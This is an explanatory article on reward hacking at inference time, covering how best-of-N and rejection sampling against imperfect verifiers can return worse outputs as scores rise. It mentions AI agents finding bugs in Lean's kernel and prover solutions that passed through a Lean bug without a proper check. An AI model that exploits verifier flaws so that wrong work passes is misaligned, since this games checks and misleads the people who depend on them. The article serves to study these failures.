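# Reward hacking and verifier quality when a reward model selects a language model's outputs

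## What does it mean to let a reward model choose among outputs?

A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so asking it the same question fifty times produces a range of answers. On a hard question, perhaps only a few of them are right. The simplest way to use this variation is best-of-N sampling, which draws many answers, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the model. All the extra computation happens during inference, when a finished model answers questions.

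The hard part of choosing among outputs is scoring them. A program can score code by running tests on it, and can score answers to most arithmetic questions by comparing them with a known answer, but many questions people ask a language model have neither tests nor a known answer. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a numerical score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists among the main advantages of reward models that they work on new questions and in domains where correct answers are missing, expensive or hard to check.

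The model that writes the answers is the generator. Each answer it draws, reasoning included, is a candidate. A verifier is anything that scores or accepts candidates, which could be a test suite or a person but in this field is usually a learned reward model. In those terms, best-of-N takes four lines:

1. Draw N candidates from the generator, each independently of the others.
2. Score every candidate with the verifier.
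3. Find the highest score.
4. Return the candidate that has it and discard the rest.

The number of candidates, N, varies widely between studies. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which was among the first papers to train verifiers for mathematics, mostly used 100 candidates per problem. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used up to 1,860.

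### Voting instead of picking

Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, chooses among candidates without a verifier by returning the most frequent final answer. Weighted voting combines this with a verifier by adding up the verifier scores of the candidates that share each final answer and returning the answer with the highest total.

Majority voting, best-of-N and weighted voting can each pick a different answer. Suppose a language model generates six solutions to a word problem. Three end in 12, with verifier scores of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20. Two end in 15, with scores of 0.80 and 0.75, and one ends in 18, with a score of 0.92. Majority voting returns 12 and best-of-N returns 18. Weighted voting returns 15, because the scores add up to 0.75 for 12, 1.55 for 15 and 0.92 for 18.

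Which selection rule is most reliable depends on whether the errors come from the generator or the verifier. Majority voting uses no verifier, so verifier errors can't affect it, but it fails when the generator favors a wrong answer. If the generator reaches the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, drawing more candidates makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A good verifier could still pick out the right answer, and Liu and colleagues give this as the reason to prefer a reward model over a plain vote. Best-of-N selects the candidate with the highest score, so a single badly overrated candidate is enough to spoil the result. Weighted voting reduces that risk, because a lone overrated candidate has to outweigh the combined scores behind another answer. However, when Lightman and colleagues tried weighted voting with their best verifier, they saw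 no noticeable improvement over best-of-N.

Voting also works only when a program can check whether answers match, as it can with numbers or multiple-choice letters. Two essays or two large pieces of code will almost never match, so a verifier is hard to do without for such tasks.

### Scoring whole answers and scoring steps

An outcome reward model gives one score to a finished answer. To train one for mathematics, developers take problems with known answers, have the generator attempt each problem many times, and mark every attempt right or wrong by its final answer. The reward model then learns to predict the mark. If y is the mark (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and r is the predicted probability that the attempt is right, training minimises the cross-entropy loss

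−[y ln r + (1 − y) ln(1 − r)]

averaged over all attempts. A prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1 if the attempt was right and about 2.3 if it was wrong, so confident mistakes are expensive. The marks themselves are not perfect. An attempt that stumbles on the right number through bad reasoning counts as right, a flaw that Cobbe and colleagues already pointed out in their own training data.

Open-ended requests have no such marks, since nobody can grade a poem as correct. Instead, people compare two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. In the standard version, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores determines the predicted probability that a person would prefer one answer to the other. The term "outcome reward model" doesn't have a single agreed meaning. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*,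 Lambert (2026) reserves it for models that learn from right-or-wrong marks, whereas Liu and colleagues apply it to any reward model that scores a complete response. The wider sense is more convenient for selection, because best-of-N uses both kinds of score in the same way.

A step verifier, or process reward model (PRM), scores each step in a chain of reasoning. Lightman and colleagues had people read model-written solutions and label each step positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. This produced a training set of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Step labels are useful because they show where a solution went wrong, which a wrong final answer does not.

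Human labels on that scale are expensive, so many later projects produce labels automatically. The usual method has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and records how often it reaches the correct answer. The resulting score estimates how likely the step is to lead to the right answer, whereas a human label records a judgment of whether the step is correct. These can differ because a valid step may not help the model reach the answer.

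Both kinds of verifier may also write a critique before giving a score. The most common example is an "LLM judge", a language model instructed to grade other models' answers.

### Turning step scores into one score

Best-of-N requires one score per candidate, but a step verifier produces one for each step. The common ways to reduce these to a single score are to take the lowest, multiply them all together, or use only the last.

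Suppose two solutions to the same problem each have four steps. Solution A is correct but does something unusual in its third step, and its step scores are 0.95, 0.90, 0.60 and 0.95. Solution B reads smoothly but contains an error, and its step scores are 0.90, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.90.

| Rule | Solution A (correct) | Solution B (wrong) | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.85 | B |
| Product | 0.49 | 0.62 | B |
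| Last step | 0.95 | 0.90 | A |

Minimum and product both return the wrong solution. A plain average would do the same, with 0.85 for A against 0.89 for B.

The last-step rule got lucky here because it ignored the one score that happened to be unfair to A, so this example doesn't show that the last step is the best one to use. The minimum rates a solution by its weakest step, which suits mathematics, where one error is usually fatal. The product is the probability that every step is correct, if the step scores are accurate probabilities, which is why Lightman and colleagues chose it. However, it penalizes long solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, and twenty to 0.36. The last-step rule makes sense when each score estimates the chance that the whole solution will end up right, because the final estimate then takes every earlier step into account. If each score only measures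 whether its own step is correct, the last step can score well even when it builds on an earlier error.

The choice between minimum and product may matter less than the example suggests. When Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, they solved 78.2% of their test problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. When they counted neutral steps as negative, the product solved 77.4% and the minimum 77.8%. Liu and colleagues cite a comparison in which the best rule seemed to depend on the design of the step verifier. The bigger problem in the example is that the verifier gave a valid step 0.60 and a faulty one at least 0.85, which no rule for combining scores can reliably fix.

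### Proxy scores, coverage and two kinds of error

A verifier's score is a proxy score. It stands in for true quality, which is what the user wants, such as a correct solution or a helpful reply. Best-of-N uses only the proxy score, so under the product rule it ranks B above A, even though A has the higher true quality.

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one candidate is correct. It sets an upper limit on the share of problems that the whole system gets right, because the verifier can only select a correct answer if the pool contains one. Suppose the generator solves a certain kind of problem only 5% of the time. Among 100 independent candidates, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. But the pool then contains about five correct candidates and 95 wrong ones, and the verifier still has to rank one of the five first. Adding candidates to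 a pool never lowers coverage, but the verifier may get worse at finding a correct candidate as the number of wrong ones grows.

A false positive is a wrong candidate or step that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct one that it rejects. With a pass mark of 0.7 per step, B's faulty step is a false positive and A's unusual third step is a false negative. The false positive rate is the share of wrong candidates or steps that the verifier accepts. In selection, a false positive can do more harm than a false negative. If the verifier rejects one of five correct candidates, four remain, but a single false positive with a high enough score becomes the answer. Cobbe and colleagues use "false positive" differently, to mean a training solution with flawed reasoning and a correct final answer.

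KL divergence is often used to measure how far selection moves the distribution of answers from the one the generator produces on its own. It is zero if selection changes nothing and grows as selection returns answers that the generator would rarely have given unaided. For best-of-N, if no two candidates tie, the divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 for N = 4 and 3.6 for N = 100. This formula doesn't depend on the verifier's quality, so a good verifier and a terrible one move the distribution equally far, though in different directions.

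### Why "reward hacking" is the right name

The term reward hacking comes from reinforcement learning, where a model in training drifts towards whatever earns a high reward, including behaviour that earns it only because the reward is faulty. The term may seem out of place for best-of-N, which, as Lambert stresses, leaves the underlying model unchanged. The generator never receives a score, and its hundredth candidate comes from the same distribution as its first.

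Optimisation needs only variation and a rule for what to keep, so it can happen without any learning. Blind sampling produces varied candidates, and the verifier scores a few of them too high. Selection then keeps the candidates with the highest scores, so the verifier's errors determine what the user gets even though the generator has no intention to mislead.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's worth wins and that estimate is typically too high. The paper's formal definition doesn't involve training either. It applies to any selection method with a parameter that controls how hard it selects, such as N in best-of-N, where raising the parameter increases both the expected proxy score and the KL divergence. Reward hacking at inference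 occurs if there is a setting beyond which expected true quality falls while the proxy score and KL divergence keep rising, and selecting past that setting is over-optimisation.

Best-of-N is also mathematically related to training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way to train a model against a reward model, typically aims for a high proxy score with a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. Best-of-N trades off the same two quantities, and Khalaf and colleagues cite a result that the two methods can be equivalent in the limit. At ordinary values of N, however, selection stays much closer to the original model than training can go. An answer that the generator gives once in a million draws has roughly a one in 10,000 chance of appearing among 100 candidates, however high the verifier would score it, whereas training could in principle make that answer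 routine. So best-of-N can only exploit verifier errors that already occur in the generator's samples, though a large enough set of candidates may contain many of them.

### Where such selection is in use

Some chat products may use a reward model to choose among outputs. Lambert writes that techniques related to best-of-N are common in the "Pro" tiers that spend extra computation on a query. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model as GPT-5.5, run with parallel computation at inference. This is only limited evidence that a reward model selects the output, because a system can also merge or revise its parallel attempts, and it need not use a reward model.

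Coding tools are more explicit about selecting among outputs. *Codex Cloud Exec Best-of-N* (2026), a guide for developers, explains how to have OpenAI's coding agent Codex make two, three or four independent attempts at one task and pick the best result. Cursor, another coding tool, added an automatic judge in version 2.2. Once all the parallel agents finish, the judge evaluates each solution, picks a winner and attaches a comment explaining the choice. An N of four is small by research standards, but each candidate is an entire coding session.

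Developers also use this process to make training data. In rejection sampling, they generate candidates, keep those with the highest scores, and fine-tune the model on them, so any errors in the selection end up in the model.

The method has spread beyond text. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine it in models of the kind that control robots, which turn images and instructions into actions, using verifier scores for both safety and task success. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured candidates whose predicted scores were too high.

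## What happens when a pass-or-fail verifier accepts some wrong answers?

The simplest verifier only accepts or rejects each candidate, as a test suite does with a program. Systems usually use it by drawing and checking candidates one at a time until one passes. This is called rejection sampling. The same name is used for a method of making training data, but here the first candidate to pass goes to the user.

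For a given problem, let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, a the false positive rate (the share of wrong candidates that the verifier accepts), and b the false negative rate (the share of correct candidates that it rejects). If p = 0.2, a = 0.1 and b = 0, then about 200 of 1,000 candidates are correct, and all of them pass. About 80 of the 800 wrong candidates also pass, so about 71% of the 280 accepted candidates are correct.

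In general, a draw yields a correct candidate that passes with probability p(1 − b), and a wrong candidate that passes with probability (1 − p)a. The share of passing candidates that are correct is therefore

p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

The number of samples doesn't appear in this formula. With 10,000 draws, 2,800 candidates pass and 2,000 of them are correct, which is 71% again. Extra draws only raise the chance that at least one candidate passes. Each draw here passes with probability 0.28, so ten draws produce at least one pass about 96% of the time, and the system returns a correct answer about 69% of the time. A thousand draws would raise the rate of correct answers to 71%, and drawing more wouldn't improve it further.

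The ceiling is much lower on problems that the generator rarely solves. If p falls to 0.05 and the verifier stays the same, 50 correct and 95 wrong candidates out of every 1,000 pass, so the ceiling is about 34%. A pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is correct by (1 − b)/a, which is 10 in this example, so odds of 1 to 4 become 10 to 4, and odds of 1 to 19 become 10 to 19. Reaching 95% accuracy at p = 0.05 would require a multiplier of 361, which means a false positive rate below 0.3%. The low ceiling therefore limits resampling on the problems where people have most reason to draw many candidates.

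False negatives do less harm than false positives. If a = 0, every candidate that passes is correct, whatever b is, so a verifier that rejects half of all correct candidates only doubles the average number of draws, from 5 to 10 at p = 0.2. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proves the same asymmetry for step verifiers. When there are false positives, false negatives also lower the ceiling. With a = 0.1, rejecting half of the correct candidates lowers it from 71% to 56%, because fewer correct candidates pass while just as many wrong ones do. And if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem, more draws will not help.

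### Weak models and thin tests

Test suites have false positives because they can't cover every input. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the consequences using two benchmarks. HumanEval is a set of short programming tasks, each with a limited number of unit tests, which run the code on particular inputs and check the output. HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same tasks. The researchers used the HumanEval tests as the verifier and the HumanEval+ tests to determine whether a program was actually correct, so a program that passed the HumanEval tests but failed the HumanEval+ tests counted as a false positive. They drew at least 200 programs per task from most models, then repeated the experiment with 50 per task on a similar pair of benchmarks, MBPP and MBPP+.

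The false positives often had ordinary bugs. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also cut off their decimals. The original tests missed this because they contained only whole numbers. Another was supposed to sort a list of number words but dropped the duplicates. A third gave correct output but was too slow on large inputs. The wrong programs that passed were also worse written on average, with more lapses in naming, line length and comments.

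Models with lower accuracy on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For some of the weaker models, programs that passed the tests were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, the strongest model in the study. Drawing more samples doesn't change how often a passing program is correct, so these models can't match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, however many samples they draw.

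Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that happens to pass thin tests. That may be true, but the formula predicts a similar pattern without it. If every model's wrong programs passed the tests equally often, a model with a lower p would still have a larger share of wrong programs among those that pass. The correlation alone can't separate the two explanations, though the ceiling exists under either. Tasks with poor tests drove most of the effect, and such tasks were common. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

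### How many attempts are worth making?

Beyond some point, extra attempts can be harmful rather than just useless if a wrong answer is worse than no answer, as it may be when a program with a hidden bug goes into use. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a reward of 1, subtracted a penalty for a wrong program that passed, and gave zero if nothing passed. They subtracted nothing for computation, allowed up to 200 attempts and averaged over 1,000 random orderings of the samples. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, and with a high enough penalty it was zero.

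It may seem odd that later attempts are worse bets than earlier ones, since every draw on a given task has the same chance of success. The reason is that the tasks differ. The generator solves the easy ones within a few attempts, so a task that is still unsolved after several rejections is probably hard, and on hard tasks a larger share of the passing programs is wrong. The paper includes a simple model of this, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In that model 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the model gives these chances for each attempt, assuming that all earlier ones failed:

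| Attempt | A correct program passes | A wrong program passes |
|---|---|---|
| First | 56% | 11% |
| Second | 26% | 19% |
| Third | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average, so the model is effectively useless for the job.

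It is less clear how far these numbers apply to other settings. For Llama 3.1 70B, the proportion of false positives rose steeply with more attempts. For the Code Llama and Command models it rose slowly, so the best number of attempts was much higher when the penalty was small. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. They also used tests written by people, whereas in everyday use a model often has to write the tests, which could then reject correct code as well as accept wrong code. The generators are from 2024 or earlier, and a current model would have a much higher p on tasks this short. But people now give models much harder tasks, and a low p on those would bring the same problem back.

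### Moving the pass mark

Many pass-or-fail verifiers score each candidate and accept those that reach a pass mark. Raising the mark lets fewer wrong candidates through, but it also rejects more correct ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off. Each point represents one pass mark, with the share of wrong candidates that pass, a, on the horizontal axis and the share of correct candidates that pass, 1 − b, on the vertical axis. A mark so low that everything passes is at the top right, and the strictest marks are at the bottom left.

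Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove in *ROC-n-reroll* that, on a single problem, the accuracy of both rejection sampling and best-of-N depends on the generator and verifier only through p and the ROC curve.

For rejection sampling, the only point that matters is the one for the chosen pass mark. The multiplier on the odds, (1 − b)/a, is the slope of a straight line from the bottom-left corner of the plot to that point. The average number of draws is 1 / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a), so a stricter mark costs more. As the mark rises, the multiplier approaches the slope of the curve itself at the bottom-left corner. If that slope is s, accuracy approaches

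sp / (sp + 1 − p)

and no stricter mark gets past it. The exception is a verifier that scores some correct answers above every wrong one, in which case a strict enough mark gives perfect accuracy.

Best-of-N has no pass mark, and its accuracy depends on the whole curve:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) N ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF

Here F runs over all false positive rates from 0 to 1, and ψ(F) is the chance that a random candidate scores below the pass mark that gives a false positive rate of F. Best-of-N fails when a wrong candidate outscores the other N − 1, and the integral adds up the chance of this over every score the wrong candidate might have. With two candidates, the formula reduces to p² + 2p(1 − p)A, where A is the area under the ROC curve, or equivalently the chance that a random correct candidate outscores a random wrong one. With p = 0.2 and A = 0.8, going from one candidate to two raises accuracy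 from 20% to about 30%. As N grows, only the highest scores matter, and best-of-N approaches the same limit as rejection sampling.

A trial with few samples is therefore a poor guide to results with many. Results at small budgets depend mostly on how the verifier scores typical candidates, while results at large budgets depend mostly on how it handles the few candidates with the highest scores. Suppose 20% of candidates are correct (p = 0.2), and verifiers X and Y have identical ROC curves down to a pass mark that lets through 60% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. At that mark, rejection sampling with either verifier is 60% accurate and takes five draws on average. Raising X's pass mark further rejects correct and wrong candidates in equal proportion, so its accuracy stays at 60% however many draws it uses. Y has a stricter mark that still passes 50% of correct candidates but only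 1% of wrong ones, so it can reach 93% accuracy at about nine draws. X and Y would look the same in a trial that averaged five draws or fewer.

Dorner and colleagues prove a general version of this. Even if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right, and accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, the results are consistent with accuracy either improving no further or eventually becoming perfect. Without concavity, they are also consistent with accuracy falling to zero.

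The experiments tested Qwen3 and Llama models on mathematics questions from GSM8K and MATH500. Other models from the same families acted as verifiers, rating each answer from 0 to 10. On one GSM8K question, best-of-N performed almost identically with different verifiers for up to three candidates, but the results diverged with more. Over all of GSM8K, a verifier with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion at small budgets and fell behind at larger ones. On individual questions, the formulas predicted measured accuracy closely, but this was an easy test because the ROC curves and the measured accuracy came from the same 1,000 answers per question.

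Rejection sampling did better than best-of-N for the same average number of samples, as the theory predicts for concave ROC curves, but the gap closed as budgets grew. Best-of-N uses a fixed number of samples and is easy to run in parallel. The paper also shows that, when answers are either right or wrong, drawing more candidates can lower the accuracy of best-of-N only if the ROC curve is not concave. That can happen when the verifier gives its highest scores disproportionately to wrong answers, which is a greater risk with graded scores than with pass-or-fail ones.

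The ceiling probably applies to training too. Dorner and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning against a pass-or-fail reward, with a KL-divergence penalty, approaches the output of rejection sampling as the penalty shrinks to zero. A perfectly trained model would then be right exactly as often as the candidates that pass.

### Verifiers with no false positives

If the false positive rate were zero, the ceiling would disappear. A learned verifier may come close to that rate. *QED* (2026) describes a system for writing proofs about open mathematical problems. Its verifier, built on GPT-5.5, accepted 17 of 214 candidate proofs, and specialists upheld all 17. But the sample is small. Even if one in ten accepted proofs were wrong, all 17 would be correct about one time in six.

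Exact checkers are designed to accept no wrong answers. The best known is Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. A small program called the kernel does the checking. If the kernel accepts only valid proofs, then a = 0, and a generator that finds a proof once in ten thousand attempts is good enough for anyone who has enough compute for the attempts. Checkers written for a single problem are less dependable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) notes that another benchmark, which has a custom checking program for each open problem, dropped two problems in July 2026 because their checkers could not recognize correct solutions reliably enough.

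Lean's kernel has had bugs, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes AI agents as very effective at finding them. In response, Lean now comes with four additional kernels. One, con-leche, has a formal proof of its own consistency, which rules out programming mistakes in that kernel as a source of false positives. Breitner, who supervised that work, had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug without being told to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). But selection can favor a proof that exploits a bug even if the model didn't intend to. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports that a bug outside the kernel in older versions of Lean let some proofs appear to succeed without a proper kernel check. At least three published solutions from the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on it.

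The larger gap is between the formal statement and the intended question. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, but a person or a model has to get that statement right. Small slips can change what a theorem means. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. In five widely used benchmarks and their variants, Ammanamanchi and colleagues found 398 defects that a machine could confirm, such as false statements and contradictory assumptions. They also describe how Aristotle, an AI prover, solved the formal version of Problem 124 from a well-known list of questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

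More samples can't fix a misstated problem, because every candidate answers the same wrong question. If the formal statement is unprovable, the verifier rejects every correct answer. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 such statements, on which two provers had scored zero. One prover then solved three of them and the other solved two. If the generator writes the formal statement as well as the proof, selection could make matters worse, since weaker statements are easier to prove and so more likely to pass.

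For a famous problem, people can close this gap. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a 17-million-line AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the proof on four criteria, two of which concern the statement being proved. Experts had already vetted the wording of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly.

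Less prominent results rarely get such scrutiny. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the code for about 38 of those results doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume so.

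Models can help check whether formal statements match informal ones, but they also make errors. For *LeanReviewBench*, Qiu, Shen and colleagues (2026) collected 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from 18 Lean projects and judged that 110 didn't match. They searched the projects' histories for likely mismatches, so these numbers don't show how common mismatches are. The best of six models, GPT-6.1 Sol, judged 83% of the pairs correctly. That figure partly measures agreement between models, because another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, supplied the initial labels and a person reviewed only the cases it was unsure about. A system that relies on such a model to approve its formal statements again has a verifier with false positives, which limit the accuracy the system can reach.

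## Why can the chosen output get worse while its score rises?

On any one problem, a pass-or-fail verifier with false positives caps accuracy, but drawing more candidates never lowers it. With graded scores, though, the answer that best-of-N returns may get worse as N grows, even as its score keeps rising.

Suppose 100 candidates are equally good, and the verifier scores each one with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. Best-of-N returns the candidate with the largest positive error, about 2.5 points on average. The verifier is unbiased, since its errors average zero across all candidates, but best-of-N almost always picks an overrated one. If the candidates also differ in quality, the winner may score highest because it is good, because its error is large, or both. On average, it is then better than a typical candidate, but by less than the difference in their scores.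 This overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it grows with the number of candidates.

### Why random noise isn't enough

The winner's curse makes the gains from selection smaller than they look. It doesn't by itself make the returned answer worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which the score S is the true quality X plus an independent error Z, and both X and Z follow normal distributions. Among candidates with score s, the average true quality is

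E[X | S = s] = E[X] + (s − E[S]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The fraction at the end is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences in quality. If it is one half, a candidate that scores 3 points above average is 1.5 points better than average. With a standard deviation of 1 for both quality and error, best-of-N gives these averages:

| N | Score of the winner | True quality of the winner |
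|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The gap between score and quality widens with each row of the table, but quality never falls. A noisier verifier only slows the improvement. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of quality, best-of-100 gains 0.79 points instead of 1.77. Gao and colleagues point out that quality fell in their experiments, so something other than this kind of noise must have caused the drop.

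Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) extend the result well beyond the normal distribution in *Whether or Where?*. They prove that quality never falls as long as the error is independent of quality and has a log-concave density, meaning that the logarithm of the density never curves upward. Quality can therefore fall only if the error has a different kind of distribution, such as one with heavy tails, or depends on the answer.

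### Errors at the top of the ranking

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so it is convenient to replace each score by its percentile u among the generator's answers to the same question. A random candidate is equally likely to have any percentile between 0 and 1. The best of N has a percentile below u only if all N candidates do, which has probability u^N, so the winner's percentile has density N u^(N−1) and averages N/(N + 1). If Q(u) is the average true quality of candidates at percentile u, the expected quality of the returned answer is

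V(N) = ∫₀¹ Q(u) N u^(N−1) du

As N grows, this integral depends on an ever smaller part of the curve Q near u = 1. At N = 64, the winner comes from above the 98.9th percentile half the time.

Now suppose that a verifier ranks candidates perfectly up to the 95th percentile, where true quality equals u, but that everything above the 95th percentile is worthless. The integral then comes to

V(N) = N/(N + 1) × 0.95^(N+1)

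| N | Average percentile of the winner | Chance that the winner is worthless | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 19% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 56% | 0.39 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 96% | 0.04 |

The chosen output's quality peaks when the verifier picks from four candidates. With 16 candidates, quality is already below that of a single random answer, and with 64 it is almost zero, even though the chosen output's score rises at every step. This decline would be hard to predict from the verifier's overall accuracy, because the verifier ranks about 90% of random pairs correctly.

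Khalaf and colleagues built a similar example with real text. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and used a proxy score that matched the true score except among the highest-scoring responses, where they reversed the relationship. As N increased, true quality first rose and then fell.

Real verifiers could plausibly have a bad zone like this. A reward model learns from ordinary answers, and the candidates with the most extreme scores may be unlike any of them. For example, Gao and colleagues explain that if longer answers are always better in the training data, the reward model may learn to reward length without limit, although past some point extra length adds nothing. They call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being reliable once people optimize for it. They expect it to be the main cause of the declines they measured, but they didn't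 isolate it from other causes.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can also decline when errors are independent of it, if very large errors are common enough. A distribution has heavy tails if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct).

Suppose that half of the candidates are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. A candidate that scores 10 is then either good with an error of 9 or bad with an error of 10. If errors are normal with standard deviation 1, an error of 9 is over 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so the candidate is almost certainly good. With Laplace errors, whose density falls by the same factor for every extra point, the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely however high the score. With heavy-tailed errors, the two become almost equally likely as scores rise, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. The table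 gives the chance that a candidate with a given score is good, using Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom as the heavy-tailed case.

| Score | Normal errors | Laplace errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

Gui and colleagues prove that these three patterns hold generally when quality is bounded and the errors are independent of it. As N grows, the quality of the chosen output approaches the maximum with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors, and falls back to that of a random candidate with heavy-tailed errors. They also ran simulations with up to 512 candidates using Student's t errors, which are heavy-tailed. With six or fewer degrees of freedom, quality declined at every noise level they tried. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 candidates, although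 in theory it must eventually fall.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a related result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for quality that has no upper limit. If independent errors have much heavier tails than quality does, average quality returns to its starting level as the score threshold for accepting candidates keeps rising. If the errors have sufficiently light tails, average quality grows without limit.

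Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in practice and found little sign of them. The reward model Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed, as were a smaller reward model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were harder to classify. Light-tailed scores make it likely, though not certain, that the errors are light-tailed too. Since Gao and colleagues had nonetheless seen quality fall, Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors of the reward models in Gao's study probably depended on quality.

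Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the catastrophic outcome in training. Bounding the reward doesn't help best-of-N, because squashing all scores into the range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged and the same candidate is selected.

### When wrong answers have noisier scores

Independent errors can at worst make selection no better than picking a candidate at random, but in the 95th-percentile example quality fell far below that level. To cause such a drop, the errors must favor bad answers at the top of the ranking. This can happen when a verifier scores bad answers less consistently than good ones.

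Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose that scores for correct answers follow a normal distribution with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and scores for wrong answers follow one with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. With few candidates, the means matter most. With many, the standard deviations do, because the highest of n normal scores is roughly the mean plus σ√(2 ln n). If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. The highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at around

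n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

This is only a rough guide to the best N, and it ignores how common correct answers are, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the standard deviations. If the means are 1 point apart and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, n* is about 7. If the larger standard deviation is 1.25 instead, n* is about 3,000. A slight change in the verifier could therefore determine whether the decline starts early enough for anyone to notice or lies beyond any realistic sampling budget.

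Yano and colleagues compared this picture with the scores that six reward models gave to a public collection of 10,000 answers per problem in mathematics and programming. Correct answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had the larger variance, with one reward model as the main exception. This combination leads to a decline in accuracy and produces an ROC curve that isn't concave. Dorner and colleagues showed that when answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can lose accuracy only if the ROC curve isn't concave.

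Gui and colleagues prove a more general version. If the reward model's errors are normally distributed but their size depends on the answer's quality, then as N grows, best-of-N selects answers from whichever quality level has the largest errors. If the worst answers have the noisiest scores, best-of-N returns one of them once N is large enough.

An example from Kwa and colleagues shows that the verifier's errors needn't be biased at any level of quality. True quality follows a standard normal distribution. The verifier scores unusually good or bad answers exactly, but it adds zero-mean normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within 1 point of average. Very high scores then come almost entirely from these ordinary answers with large positive errors, because they are much more common than answers that are truly that good. Average quality among the top scorers approaches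 1, not the 0 that Kwa and colleagues state, because the best of the ordinary answers need slightly smaller errors to reach those scores. Their point still holds, since harder selection would raise quality indefinitely without the noise.

### Does a decline always come?

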